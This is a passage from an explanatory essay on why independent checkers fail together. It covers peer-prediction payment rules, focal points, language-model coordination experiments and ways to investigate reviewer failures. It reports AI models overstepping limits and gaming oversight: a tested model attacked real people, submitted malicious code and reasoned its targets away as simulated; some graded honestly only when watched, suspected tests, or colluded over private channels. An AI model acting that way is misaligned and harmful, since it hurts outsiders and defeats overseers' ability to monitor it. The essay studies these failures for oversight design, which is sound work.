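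The company can get this result without paying for agreement if colleagues make life unpleasant for anyone who objects alone. In this example, if Ines loses nothing by passing, the benefit to her of objecting together with Paul has to be at least 1.6 times the harm of objecting alone.

### Paying for reports that nobody can verify

Economists and computer scientists have tried to fix this with better payment rules. *Peer prediction*, which Miller and co-authors introduced in 2005, pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's. It is meant for cases where nobody can look up the right answer, such as restaurant reviews, image labels, or students' grades for one another's essays.

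The usual trick is to pay checkers more for agreeing on the rarer answer. Suppose the company pays Ines $10 if she and Paul both pass a change, $20 if both report a flaw, and nothing if they differ. If she sees a flaw and Paul is honest, reporting it earns her 0.385 × $20 = $7.69 on average, and passing the change earns 0.615 × $10 = $6.15. If she sees no flaw, passing the change earns her $7.84 and inventing a flaw earns $4.32. Honesty earns her more in both cases, so it is now an equilibrium.

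But the same rule creates other equilibria:

| What both reviewers do | How often they match | Average pay for each review |
|---|---|---|
| Report what they think | 68% | $7.80 |
| Always pass | 100% | $10 |
| Always report a flaw | 100% | $20 |

The last two are called uninformative equilibria, because the reports don't depend on what anyone saw. If Paul always says "pass", Ines earns nothing by reporting a flaw, however sure she is. Both equilibria also pay more than honesty, and neither requires reading the code. Always reporting a flaw pays the most, although it would halt the company's releases.

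No choice of dollar amounts removes every uninformative equilibrium. The company compares reports only with each other, so it pays for agreement whether or not the reports are true. Miller and co-authors thought people would probably settle on honesty as the focal point anyway, since they could rarely communicate and many would prefer not to lie.

### A Halloween experiment

Gao, Mao and colleagues tested that expectation in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Players imagined themselves as children collecting sweets on Halloween. The group visits one of two kinds of house, which give out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions, and each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks each child which sweet it got and pays according to everyone's claims. The clown can't see the sweets, so he is like a company that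 can't verify a review.

Players in groups of three or four repeated the game for 20 or 30 rounds and earned a bonus equal to their average payment. Under one payment rule of the kind the experiment examined, players earned $0.91 on average if everyone told the truth. If everyone always named the same sweet, each player earned $1.20 or $1.50, depending on the sweet.

Under rules like this one, most players ended up making the same claim whatever they had received. The players couldn't talk, so Gao and colleagues inferred each one's strategy from the pattern of claims, using a statistical model that allowed the strategy to change during the game.

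They then tried rules meant to discourage empty agreement. With four players, a rule can pay the most to those who agree with the majority but not with everyone. In one example, unanimous players get $0.15 each, while honest players average $0.50. Such rules stopped players from all making the same claim but didn't make them honest. By contrast, most of the 411 people who played alone, with no peers to compare them with, told the truth throughout.

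In this experiment, paying people by comparing their reports made those reports worse. Laziness doesn't explain the result, because every player knew which sweet he had and honesty was as easy as lying. A reviewer who has to read 500 lines of code before she knows what to report has an additional reason to settle for "pass".

The set-up also made coordination easier than it might be elsewhere. After each round the players saw a summary of the others' claims, which gave them up to 30 chances to settle on an answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of this research, notes that repeating the game was a key departure from the original design. The instructions also presented false claims as perfectly acceptable, whereas most employers don't describe false reports that way.

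Gao and colleagues cite more favourable evidence from a survey by John and co-authors, in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a related payment method, the Bayesian truth serum, rewarded honesty. The method may have worked better there because respondents to an anonymous survey have little chance to learn what others are saying.

### Agreeing on something irrelevant

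Later designs tried to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proved that this is possible when each person has one of two possible observations to report. A related approach uses many cases at once and penalizes agreement that doesn't depend on the case. The company pays one unit for a match, minus the rate at which two reviewers would match if someone shuffled their verdicts among the changes. Two reviewers who always say "pass" would match just as often after shuffling, so they earn nothing.

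Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found that the weak point in such schemes is that reviewers can observe several things about each case, not just one as the designers had assumed. A student can see at a glance how long an essay is, whether its formatting is neat and how many grammatical mistakes it has. These features may have little or nothing to do with quality, but every grader sees the same ones, so graders can use them to agree.

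Code reviewers could do this with the length of a change. Honest reviewers in the running example report a flaw in 26 per cent of changes. Suppose Ines and Paul instead report one in the longest 26 per cent and pass everything else:

| What both reviewers do | Matches | Matches after shuffling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they think | 0.68 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Always pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
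| Report a flaw in the longest 26 per cent | 1 | 0.615 | 0.385 |

The reviewers who judge changes by length earn about six times as much as the honest ones. Their reports also look better to the company than honest ones, because they vary from change to change and the two reviewers always agree. If length is unrelated to security, this check provides no information about security.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that if reviewers can observe more than one thing, no payment rule based only on their reports can guarantee that honesty pays everyone at least as well as any other equilibrium. The result covers rules that don't rely on knowing in advance how the reviewers' observations are distributed, which a company would rarely know. Without that knowledge, the rule can't distinguish the observation the company wants from one that is easy to agree on.

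Their alternative is to have a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grade a random sample of the essays. A student who graded one of these essays is paid more for agreeing with the assistant, while students whose grades aren't checked receive a flat fee. No student's pay depends on what another student does, so they gain nothing by coordinating. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that replacing the flat fee with peer prediction would require more spot checks, for every suitable peer-prediction rule they knew of. Their own peer-grading system, which used spot checks, worked well over three years in a large class.

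The company still has to set the rewards carefully. If one change in ten is flawed and the trusted engineer is never wrong, Ines would agree with him 90 per cent of the time by passing everything, but only 80 per cent of the time by reporting what she thinks. The company would have to pay her at least 2.25 times as much for a confirmed flaw as for a confirmed pass, and enough in total to make reading the changes worthwhile.

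### Acting on a shared interest without a word

The players in the Halloween game wanted to match only because the payment rule rewarded it. Checkers can also coordinate tacitly to serve an interest they already share, much as firms keep prices high without discussing them.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other on a road out of town. Together they sell 10,000 litres a day. Drivers go to the cheaper one, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both stations earn 10 cents a litre, each makes $500 a day. If one cuts its price by a cent, it takes all the customers and makes $900 a day until its rival sees the new price on the sign across the road and responds. If the rival responds after a day, and the price war that follows leaves both stations earning 2 cents a litre, each makes $100 a day. The station that cut its price gains $400 on the first day and loses $400 on each day of the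 war, so the cut loses money overall if the war lasts longer than a day.

Both owners can work this out alone. To keep prices high, they only need a price that each expects the other to hold. This focal point might be a round number, the supplier's recommended price, or a legal maximum. The owners don't communicate, which is one reason such conduct is so hard to prove in court.

Something similar can happen when colleagues review each other's work. Suppose Ines reviews Paul's changes on Monday and he reviews hers on Tuesday. Both want credit for catching flaws, but they also want their own work to go out on time. If Ines holds up Paul's change over a small doubt, she can expect him to find small doubts in hers. The obvious way for both to avoid delays is to approve everything. The Friday bonus gave each reviewer a reason to approve regardless of what the other did. Here, Ines would happily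 be strict if Paul couldn't do the same to her, so her leniency depends on what she expects from him.

A focal point also helps checkers coordinate when they have to report a figure. The Gujarat auditors' false readings clustered just under the legal limit, but each plant had only one auditor, who had no other reading to match. If a plant had needed two separate auditors to report the same convenient reading, both would have known from the limit roughly what to write.

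Focal points work less well when the parties want different things. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that people often coordinated on a prominent label when every way of matching paid them equally. When the payoffs were even slightly unequal, the labels lost much of their effect and many pairs failed to match. Petrol stations with different costs may want different prices, which gives them a similar problem. Two reviewers who both want changes approved have no such conflict.

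Unequal payoffs don't always prevent tacit coordination, though. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two players, each with a square on a board, divide the discs scattered around it without communicating. Each player assigns every disc either to himself or to the other player. If they agree on a disc, its owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Each would like all the discs, but an obvious way to share them is to give each disc to the player whose square is closer. If both players claimed everything, their combined score would be about -42 points. Pairs of people scored about 51 in previously recorded games. When OpenAI's GPT-oss was paired with the recorded human choices, the combined score was about 61. The model behaved much like a program that always gives each disc to the nearer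 player. Two firms would be dividing a market by the same rule if each stayed out of the area nearer the other.

### How well language models match

AI reviewers could follow either route, so it matters how well models can match answers without communicating. The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues. They asked for any valid answer (*picking*), one that matched an unseen partner's (*coordination*), or one that differed from the partner's (*divergence*). Each of the 301 people answered 12 questions, such as naming a flower or a disease, under one of these instructions, with a $1 bonus at stake. The researchers put every question to each of the 16 models 50 times under each instruction, which produced 28,800 answers. Each run had no memory of the others.

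The agreement rate is the probability that two answers to the same question match:

| Partners | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models matched far more often than people did, but mostly because they were so alike to begin with. An incentive to match raised agreement by 17 percentage points among people, 14 among copies of the same model and 16 among different models. The copies had less room to improve, though, and the incentive removed a third of their disagreement, compared with a fifth among people. Four of the 16 models did not match more often when asked to. One Claude 4 model fell from 89 per cent to 79, perhaps because trying to anticipate its partner led it away from an answer its copies already shared.

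The models' strategies are easier to see in their written reasoning than in their answers. Another model classified the reasoning, and in the coordination treatment it found that most texts considered what the partner would find obvious or which answer was uniquely suited to matching. Such reasoning was 68 percentage points more common than in the picking treatment, but agreement was only 14 points higher. A company that looked only at the verdicts of a panel of similar models could therefore miss most of the change in how the models reached those verdicts.

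Giving different answers should be easier than giving matching ones. Two people who each choose at random from 100 cities will name different ones 99 times in 100, even if neither knows how the other thinks. The models tended to avoid obvious answers, but copies of the same model tend to settle on the same obscure city. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 gave matching answers 93 per cent of the time when they were supposed to differ, about as often as when they were supposed to match.

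The models did know enough answers to differ. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random, copies of the same model matched only 12 per cent of the time and different models 4 per cent. Raising the setting for output randomness had no statistically significant effect. Giving the models personas modelled on the human participants made them behave more like people, but they were still worse than people at differing. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on average, but it helped the weaker models, which don't reason before answering, to differ.

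A company might tell two AI reviewers to examine different parts of a large program without saying which reviewer should take which part. Copies of one model could easily choose the same part and leave the same parts unread. Using two different models reduces that risk, and assigning the parts removes it. The evidence for this comes from an experiment that used cities and flowers rather than code, and tested models that were current in November 2025. The reasoning models were better than the others at making different choices, so newer models may do better still.

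Pairing different models also lowered agreement when they were trying to match, from 72 to 53 per cent, but two different models still matched more often than two people. Mixing models therefore weakens tacit coordination without eliminating it. However, these were open questions with many possible answers, while a reviewer usually has only two. Guessing that a partner will say "approve" is much easier than guessing which flower it will name.

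### Where people match better

Aharon and colleagues compared models with people on multiple-choice questions and found that the models had an advantage, with some clear exceptions. They used 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants had to choose an option, guess what a partner would choose, or try to match the partner. The main comparison used seven open models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, with the options in three random orders.

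The models did at least as well as people on the Amsterdam questions. On the Nottingham questions, people did clearly better at guessing and matching, with the largest gaps on questions like these:

- *Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night or Wednesday evening.* People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models were split between two of the options.
- *Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada or Ontario.* Florida was the clear favourite among people. The models tended to take whichever place came first on the list.
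- *Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy.* Two people trying to match had an 87 per cent chance of doing so, usually with money. For the models the figure was 54 per cent, and their most common answer was chocolate.

When choosing from a list of years, many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number, whereas people mostly picked 2000. Two mathematicians could use a prime as a focal point, but it doesn't help someone coordinate with a partner who hasn't noticed that the number is prime.

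Part of the human lead came from pooling different models. When Aharon and colleagues scored the Llama models separately, they averaged 2.50 on the Nottingham matching questions, compared with 2.18 for people and about 1 for random choice. The Qwen models scored 2.14. Models from one family can evidently match each other's answers even where a mixed group can't.

Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning levels and found that more reasoning didn't clearly improve matching and sometimes reduced it. At the higher levels, the larger version often wrote long arguments and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. In one case it chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year.

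Choosing the first option failed in this experiment because the researchers shuffled the list. If a company gave all its AI reviewers the same form, with "approve" at the top, reviewers following that rule would all approve. The models in the Hanabi study already tended to answer "A" when they had no evidence, which would make their answers match.

Changing the instructions helped more than extra reasoning did. When told to choose as a person from Nottingham would, the models matched each other at least as well as people had, and nearly always chose Saturday night on the question about times. The models could evidently predict what people in Nottingham would choose, but didn't use that ability until the prompt told them to. A prompt that says a company's reviewers "nearly always approve" could supply a focal point in the same way, although this experiment didn't involve reviewing.

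Mixing people with GPT-oss lowered the matching score by 0.54 points on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones, compared with people alone. A person and a model seem less likely to settle on the same answer when they find different answers obvious. That advantage is probably smaller in code review, where both may have learned from the same history that most changes pass.

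## How can an outsider tell which failure has occurred?

Suppose the company hires an investigator to find out why two reviewers, Ines and Paul, approved the change that caused the leak. She starts with the approval log and a list of 1,000 past changes that turned out to be flawed. Ines and Paul each missed 98 of them. If they had erred independently, about ten would have got past both, but 52 did.

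Any of the three failures could produce these numbers. Suppose that on 950 of the changes each reviewer misses one flaw in twenty by chance, so both miss the same flaw two or three times, and that both always approve the other 50. Those 50 might be the changes due on a bonus Friday, the ones with a kind of flaw that neither reviewer learned to look for, or the work of a senior programmer whose changes each reviewer expects the other to approve.

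The log also records dates and authors. If nearly all the joint misses fall on bonus Fridays, that suggests the bonus is the cause, but the misses could also be honest mistakes, since programmers rush on Fridays and a reviewer with forty changes to read before five o'clock will miss things. To tell which, the investigator needs evidence of what Ines and Paul believed about the code and what they wanted.

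### What mortgage managers did with their own money

The same question arose about Wall Street after American house prices collapsed in 2007–2009. Banks had bought mortgages, bundled them and sold investors a claim on the payments, a practice called securitisation. The managers who priced these bundles were well placed to notice a housing bubble. They may have noticed it and kept selling because it was profitable, or they may have missed it like most other people. The official inquiry into the crisis wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions".

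*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tries to tell which failure occurred by examining managers' personal home purchases. A manager's bonus may depend on selling mortgage securities, but he has no such incentive to overpay for his own home. If he expected a crash, his home purchases should reflect that.

The researchers drew names from the registration list of the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas early in 2006, and added people from the firms most closely tied to the crisis. The 613 names yielded 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, whose property dealings could be followed in public records from 2000 to 2010. The researchers did the same for two comparison groups of 400. The first was made up of equity analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms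 and also saw their incomes rise in the boom, but had no special insight into the mortgage market. The second was made up of lawyers of similar age and location who worked outside property law, and it represented the wealthy public.

Cheng and colleagues tested for two forms of awareness. A manager with the strong form, "market timing", would have sold homes or moved somewhere cheaper in 2004–2006, before prices fell. This is a demanding standard, because moving is expensive and nobody knows when a crash will come. A manager with the weaker, "cautious" form would only have avoided buying more housing. To test for the weaker form, the researchers counted purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes. They excluded first homes, which people often buy because they have reached a certain stage of life.

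| Per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

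The managers show neither form. They sold no more than the others overall, and they bought more. In 2005, after adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, they made about seven more such purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did. The gap with the analysts is statistically clear only in that year, and the gap with the lawyers is not clear in any of the three years. The gap with the analysts was also widest where the bubble was biggest. In 2004–2005 it was about 22 purchases per 100 homeowners in Southern California and 5.5 around New York, although the Californian comparison rests on only 52 people.

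The managers' home purchases cost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's housing returns with what that person would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. On this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers who sold mortgage securities did about six percentage points worse than managers who bought them, which is evidence against the view that the sellers knew a housing crash was coming.

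The purchase data give little support to the idea that the managers foresaw the crash but bought homes anyway because they had large bonuses to spend. If they had known the bonuses would stop, they should have spent less relative to their incomes. Their average purchase instead rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, although the income data are noisy. They also did not shift the risk to their lenders, since the typical mortgage stayed near 80 per cent of the price.

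Cheng and colleagues give two important caveats. They had data on the managers' houses but not on the rest of their wealth, so a manager might have hedged without their knowing, for example by betting against homebuilders' shares, though such bets are costly and track house prices poorly. And the managers were not themselves subprime borrowers (people with weak credit records), so their housing decisions are weak evidence of what they thought about subprime loans. A manager could have believed that house prices in general were safe while knowing that particular loans in his bundles were bad. He would then have had both a blind spot about the market and a shared interest in the loans.

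The study is good evidence that these managers, as a group, didn't know a general crash was near. It can't show that they ought to have known, because a careful reader of all the evidence might have missed the bubble too. Its method could also work wherever a checker makes a private decision that depends on the same facts as the check. For example, the investigator could ask whether Ines and Paul kept their own families' records in the product after they approved the change.

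### Planting known errors

AI models have no house purchases to examine, and few workplaces keep records that useful, so an investigator usually has to run her own tests. She can add changes with known flaws to the ordinary review queue and count how many get through. This lets her measure miss rates and error correlations without waiting for a serious failure. But a planted flaw that gets past both reviewers is, by itself, as hard to interpret as a real one.

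The results are easier to interpret if she varies the flaw and the occasion separately. Suppose she plants malformed input and permission flaws, assigns them to days at random, and keeps the workload constant. If Ines catches the malformed input but misses the permission flaws every day of the week, she probably has a blind spot. If she catches both from Monday to Thursday and neither on bonus Fridays, her training can't be the cause.

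Reviewers must not be able to tell which flaws were planted. Otherwise they can catch every planted flaw and still approve work with real ones, much as some models in the peer-preservation study graded honestly only when they thought people were watching.

Hall and Thompson ran something close to this test on AI auditors. They used transcripts of AI agents in which human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging, in which it hides its abilities. Researchers had planted most of the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then cutting the instruction out of its recorded reasoning.

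A test of this kind can count only the errors that somebody already knows about. If the human labellers missed an error, an auditor that also misses it is marked correct, and one that finds it is marked down for a false alarm. Planting errors avoids this mislabelling, but the investigator can plant only the errors she thinks of. If she took the same course as Ines and Paul, it may not occur to her to plant a permission flaw.

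### Asking the checker separately

The investigator can also take a change that Ines approved, show it to her outside the review, and ask whether it lets one customer read another's records. If Ines says yes, she was able to see the flaw. Researchers recently did something similar with an AI model that had attacked a stranger.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press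 the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The model was an attacker here, not a checker, but the investigator's question about Ines also applies to it, namely whether it lacked the relevant fact or had the fact and went ahead.

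In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They let some copies of the model continue the task, with a simulator generating replies from the outside world so that nobody could be harmed. They stopped other copies and asked them a direct question.

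The added statements changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four of them in the summary, it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. Even when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions remained clear in three models, all from Anthropic.

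A correct answer shows that the checker is capable of seeing the problem, but not that the checker thought of it during the work. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. A direct question may raise the issue for the first time, so the investigator should first ask Ines whether anything is wrong with the change, and mention customer records only if she doesn't name the flaw. She probably saw it during the review if she names it at once, but may simply have failed to look if she needs the hint.

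Wrong answers are harder to interpret, because a checker that is hiding something also gives them, but the reasons behind the answer can help. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave bad reasons. In 90 per cent of its responses it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one too. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used them less often, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is finishing the task, though they concede that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

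One-sided errors don't prove a motive. A faulty scale can read two kilos light every time, and a model that has seen many staged hacking exercises might expect the next one to be staged too. But that expectation poorly explains why a model would keep attacking when its summary contains 16 corrections.

This method can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools' replies were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main replay analysis. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often suspected an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had become better at spotting tests.

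### Changing the reward and nothing else

If Ines objects to more flaws when she is rewarded for objecting, her earlier silence was at least partly due to incentives. But the reward could prompt her either to report flaws she has already seen or to read more carefully. The investigator can distinguish these effects by varying whether Ines learns of the reward before or after reading.

Suppose the investigator plants 300 similar flaws and divides them at random into three groups of 100. For the first group, Ines works on her usual terms. For the second, the investigator takes the code back after Ines has read it and only then offers a reward for each correct objection, with a penalty for false ones. For the third, Ines hears about the reward and penalty before she starts reading. The table shows how many flaws in each group Ines would report if a single cause were at work.

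| When Ines learns of the reward | She saw the flaws and kept quiet | She didn't read closely | She can't recognise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After reading | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Before reading | 70 | 70 | 20 |

A real reviewer will miss flaws for a mixture of reasons. If the three figures were 20, 25 and 70, Ines had been withholding about five flaws in a hundred, would have found another 45 if she had tried harder, and was unable to find the remaining 30. The Gujarat trial changed the auditors' pay before they took their measurements, so it can't distinguish auditors who hid their measurements from auditors who never took them.

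The test is easy to run on an AI grader. The tester gives it the same work twice, but only once tells it that a low mark will cause the other model to be shut down. Any systematic difference in the marks must come from that statement. The test won't show whether the grader cares about the other model or is acting out a role.

A reward also emboldens a reviewer who fears standing alone, so the investigator can't use the "after reading" row to tell a shared interest from tacit coordination. To distinguish them, the investigator has to change something else.

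### Changing what a checker expects of the others

Telling Ines that Paul has objected and seeing whether she joins him is an imperfect test, because she learns both that she won't be alone and that a competent colleague found something wrong. The second is evidence about the code, so even a reviewer with an ordinary blind spot might look again and occasionally find the flaw.

The investigator can remove the second effect by making Paul's objections uninformative. Suppose the investigator arranges for Paul to object to every change for a week, sound or flawed, and tells Ines but not the rest of the team. A manager settles split votes, so Ines's approval still counts. If Ines objects, the team will see Paul objecting too, but she can't learn anything from his objection about whether a particular change is flawed.

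If Ines normally reports 20 of every 100 planted flaws and this week reports 60, but objects to sound changes no more often than usual, she had been noticing flaws but not reporting them because she expected to be alone in objecting. If her objections to sound changes rise just as much, she is only following the new obvious answer and may not be reading the code. If neither rate changes, her expectations of Paul were not what kept her quiet. Ballestero and colleagues relied on the same principle when they varied only whether an answer had to match a partner's.

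### Running the same job with one thing changed

A tester can easily restart a group of AI agents and rerun a whole job with one thing changed. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *COLOSSEUM* to look for collusion. Their agents had to cooperate on tasks such as dividing up software work or scheduling hospital patients. Each task had an explicit score for the whole group, so the researchers could calculate how much better each agent might have done and whether a particular pair was gaining relative to the rest.

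In the control runs, all the agents talked on one public channel. In the next set, two of them also had a private channel, with their instructions unchanged. In a third set, the instructions told those two to maximise their own combined reward. A language model also scored the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

| Change from the control runs | Private channel only | Private channel and a new objective |
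|---|---|---|
| The pair gained relative to the others | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted any gain above zero. If the private channel made no difference, roughly half the models would still show a gain by luck, and 11 or more of the 19 would do so about a third of the time. Fifteen or more would do so only about 1 per cent of the time, so the new objective almost certainly mattered.

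A pair can also gain from a private channel without plotting, because talking helps them organise their work. In one private message that Nakamura and colleagues print, an agent claims the job of copying posters because it suits its skills and suggests that its partner pick something else to avoid duplication. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they infer collusion from behaviour rather than intent, and that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. Another control that could help is to give the same pair a second channel that everyone can read. If the pair gains just as much that way, secrecy was not the reason for the gain.

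The runs also show why an investigator should compare messages with actions. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". Across the models, the pair's gain and the collusion score were barely correlated. Someone who read only the messages would have accused some innocent pairs and cleared some that had gained at the others' expense.

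### Plus factors in competition law

Courts have long had to decide whether firms that behave alike have agreed to do so, and they can't rerun a market with one thing changed to find out. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Firms that match each other's prices without any agreement don't violate it. Judges therefore look for "plus factors", further facts that make an agreement more likely than a set of separate decisions.

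In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they stop supplying their better films to cinemas that charged low prices or ran double features. Each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement although nobody could prove that they had discussed it. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the others, but all of them could profit by complying together, and each knew that the rest had the same letter. Ines and Paul never received a proposal that each knew the other had seen.

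In *In re Flat Glass Antitrust Litigation* (2004), a federal appeals court considered glass makers that had raised their prices in step. It looked for the usual signs of conspiracy, which were a motive to conspire, conduct that would have hurt a firm acting alone, and traditional evidence such as an exchange of assurances. The court warned that motive and apparent self-sacrifice prove little when there are only a few sellers. The two petrol stations in the last section would show both, even though their owners have never spoken. The court therefore put the most weight on evidence that the firms had been in touch.

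The investigator can adapt this method. She can look for a reviewer acting against their own recorded opinion, rather than a firm acting against its interest. For example, a reviewer might approve something an hour after writing a private note of doubt. She can also look for sudden joint changes. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court gave the example of competitors that all make complex and unprecedented price changes at the same time for no other visible reason. If both reviewers stopped flagging a certain kind of flaw in the same week, with no change in their tools or instructions, shared training would be a poor explanation.

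But courts have a narrower question to answer than she does. Section 1 doesn't cover firms that make the same honest mistake or firms that follow each other without an agreement, so courts have little need to tell the two apart. Plus factors work well for detecting agreements, but they were never meant to distinguish a blind spot from tacit coordination.

### When interest shapes belief

All these tests assume that what a checker wants is separate from what she sees. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore disputed this in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), written after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. They argued that most bad audits come from honest accountants whose interests bias their judgement without their noticing, especially where the rules leave room for interpretation.

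In one of their experiments, people read the same information about a company that was up for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's, and their valuations favoured their clients. The researchers then asked for private estimates and promised to pay the auditors for coming close to the figure that impartial experts had given. The sellers' auditors still valued the company about 30 per cent higher than the buyers' auditors did. The payment gave both groups a reason to be accurate, so they had apparently come to believe their own valuations.

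Interest in the ordinary sense may not be necessary. James Kwak, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), argued that financial regulators can take on the outlook of bankers without a bribe or the hope of a job. They may think of bankers as people like themselves, look up to them, or know many of them socially. This is hard to prove because a regulator who has absorbed the industry's view, one who hopes to work for a bank, and one who has weighed the evidence and agrees with the banks may all write the same lenient rule.

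The mortgage managers fit this objection well. Cheng and colleagues note that ignorance of the bubble is just what one would find if badly designed incentives had distorted the managers' beliefs, and that their tests can't identify the reason for the ignorance. The people who sold mortgage securities had the most to gain from believing in them, and they did worst with their own houses. (Optimists may also be more likely to take such jobs.)

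So the investigator can't conclude from an honest mistake that interest played no part in it. She can still find out whether removing the interest would help the checker notice such mistakes again, and how soon. The answer depends on when the interest affects the checker's judgment.

If a shared interest affects only what Ines reports, removing it helps at once, even with changes she has already read. If it affects how she reads, removing it helps only with changes she has not yet read. The auditors in Bazerman's experiment seem to fit the second case, because a reward for accuracy helped them little once they had read the file from one side's point of view. Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and others found in a 1995 experiment on legal bargaining that people who learned which side they were on only after reading the case were much less biased than people who knew beforehand. If years of self-interest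 or friendly contact have left Ines with a blind spot, removing the interest today may change nothing.

The findings of the Gujarat trial and of Bazerman and his co-authors can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, if self-interest distorts belief mainly where the evidence is open to argument. A smoke reading leaves much less room for interpretation than the value of a company, so an auditor can convince himself of a generous valuation more easily than of a number he never measured.

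When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 the same question after each further step of the attack, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. An investigator who wants to know what a checker could see when it made a decision should therefore ask as close to that moment as possible.

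## What does keeping the checkers' information separate repair?

If the investigator finds that Ines lets more flaws through when she can see that Paul has already approved a change, the company can stop showing her his verdict. It can also withhold facts that could sway her but don't bear on the question, such as how senior the programmer is. And it can give checkers different evidence, so that they don't both rely on the same document or informant. These ways of separating information guard against different errors, and a mistake the FBI's fingerprint examiners made in 2004 involved at least the first two.

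### Four examiners and one fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of them to the FBI. The FBI's computer searched its databases for similar prints and listed up to 20 candidates per search. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, decided that the fourth candidate on one list, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left one of the prints. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and he spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

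FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every match. Green's unit chief, Michael Wieners, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience. Massey knew a colleague had already declared a match, and he confirmed it. Wieners then looked over their results and agreed. After the arrest, a judge appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, who also agreed.

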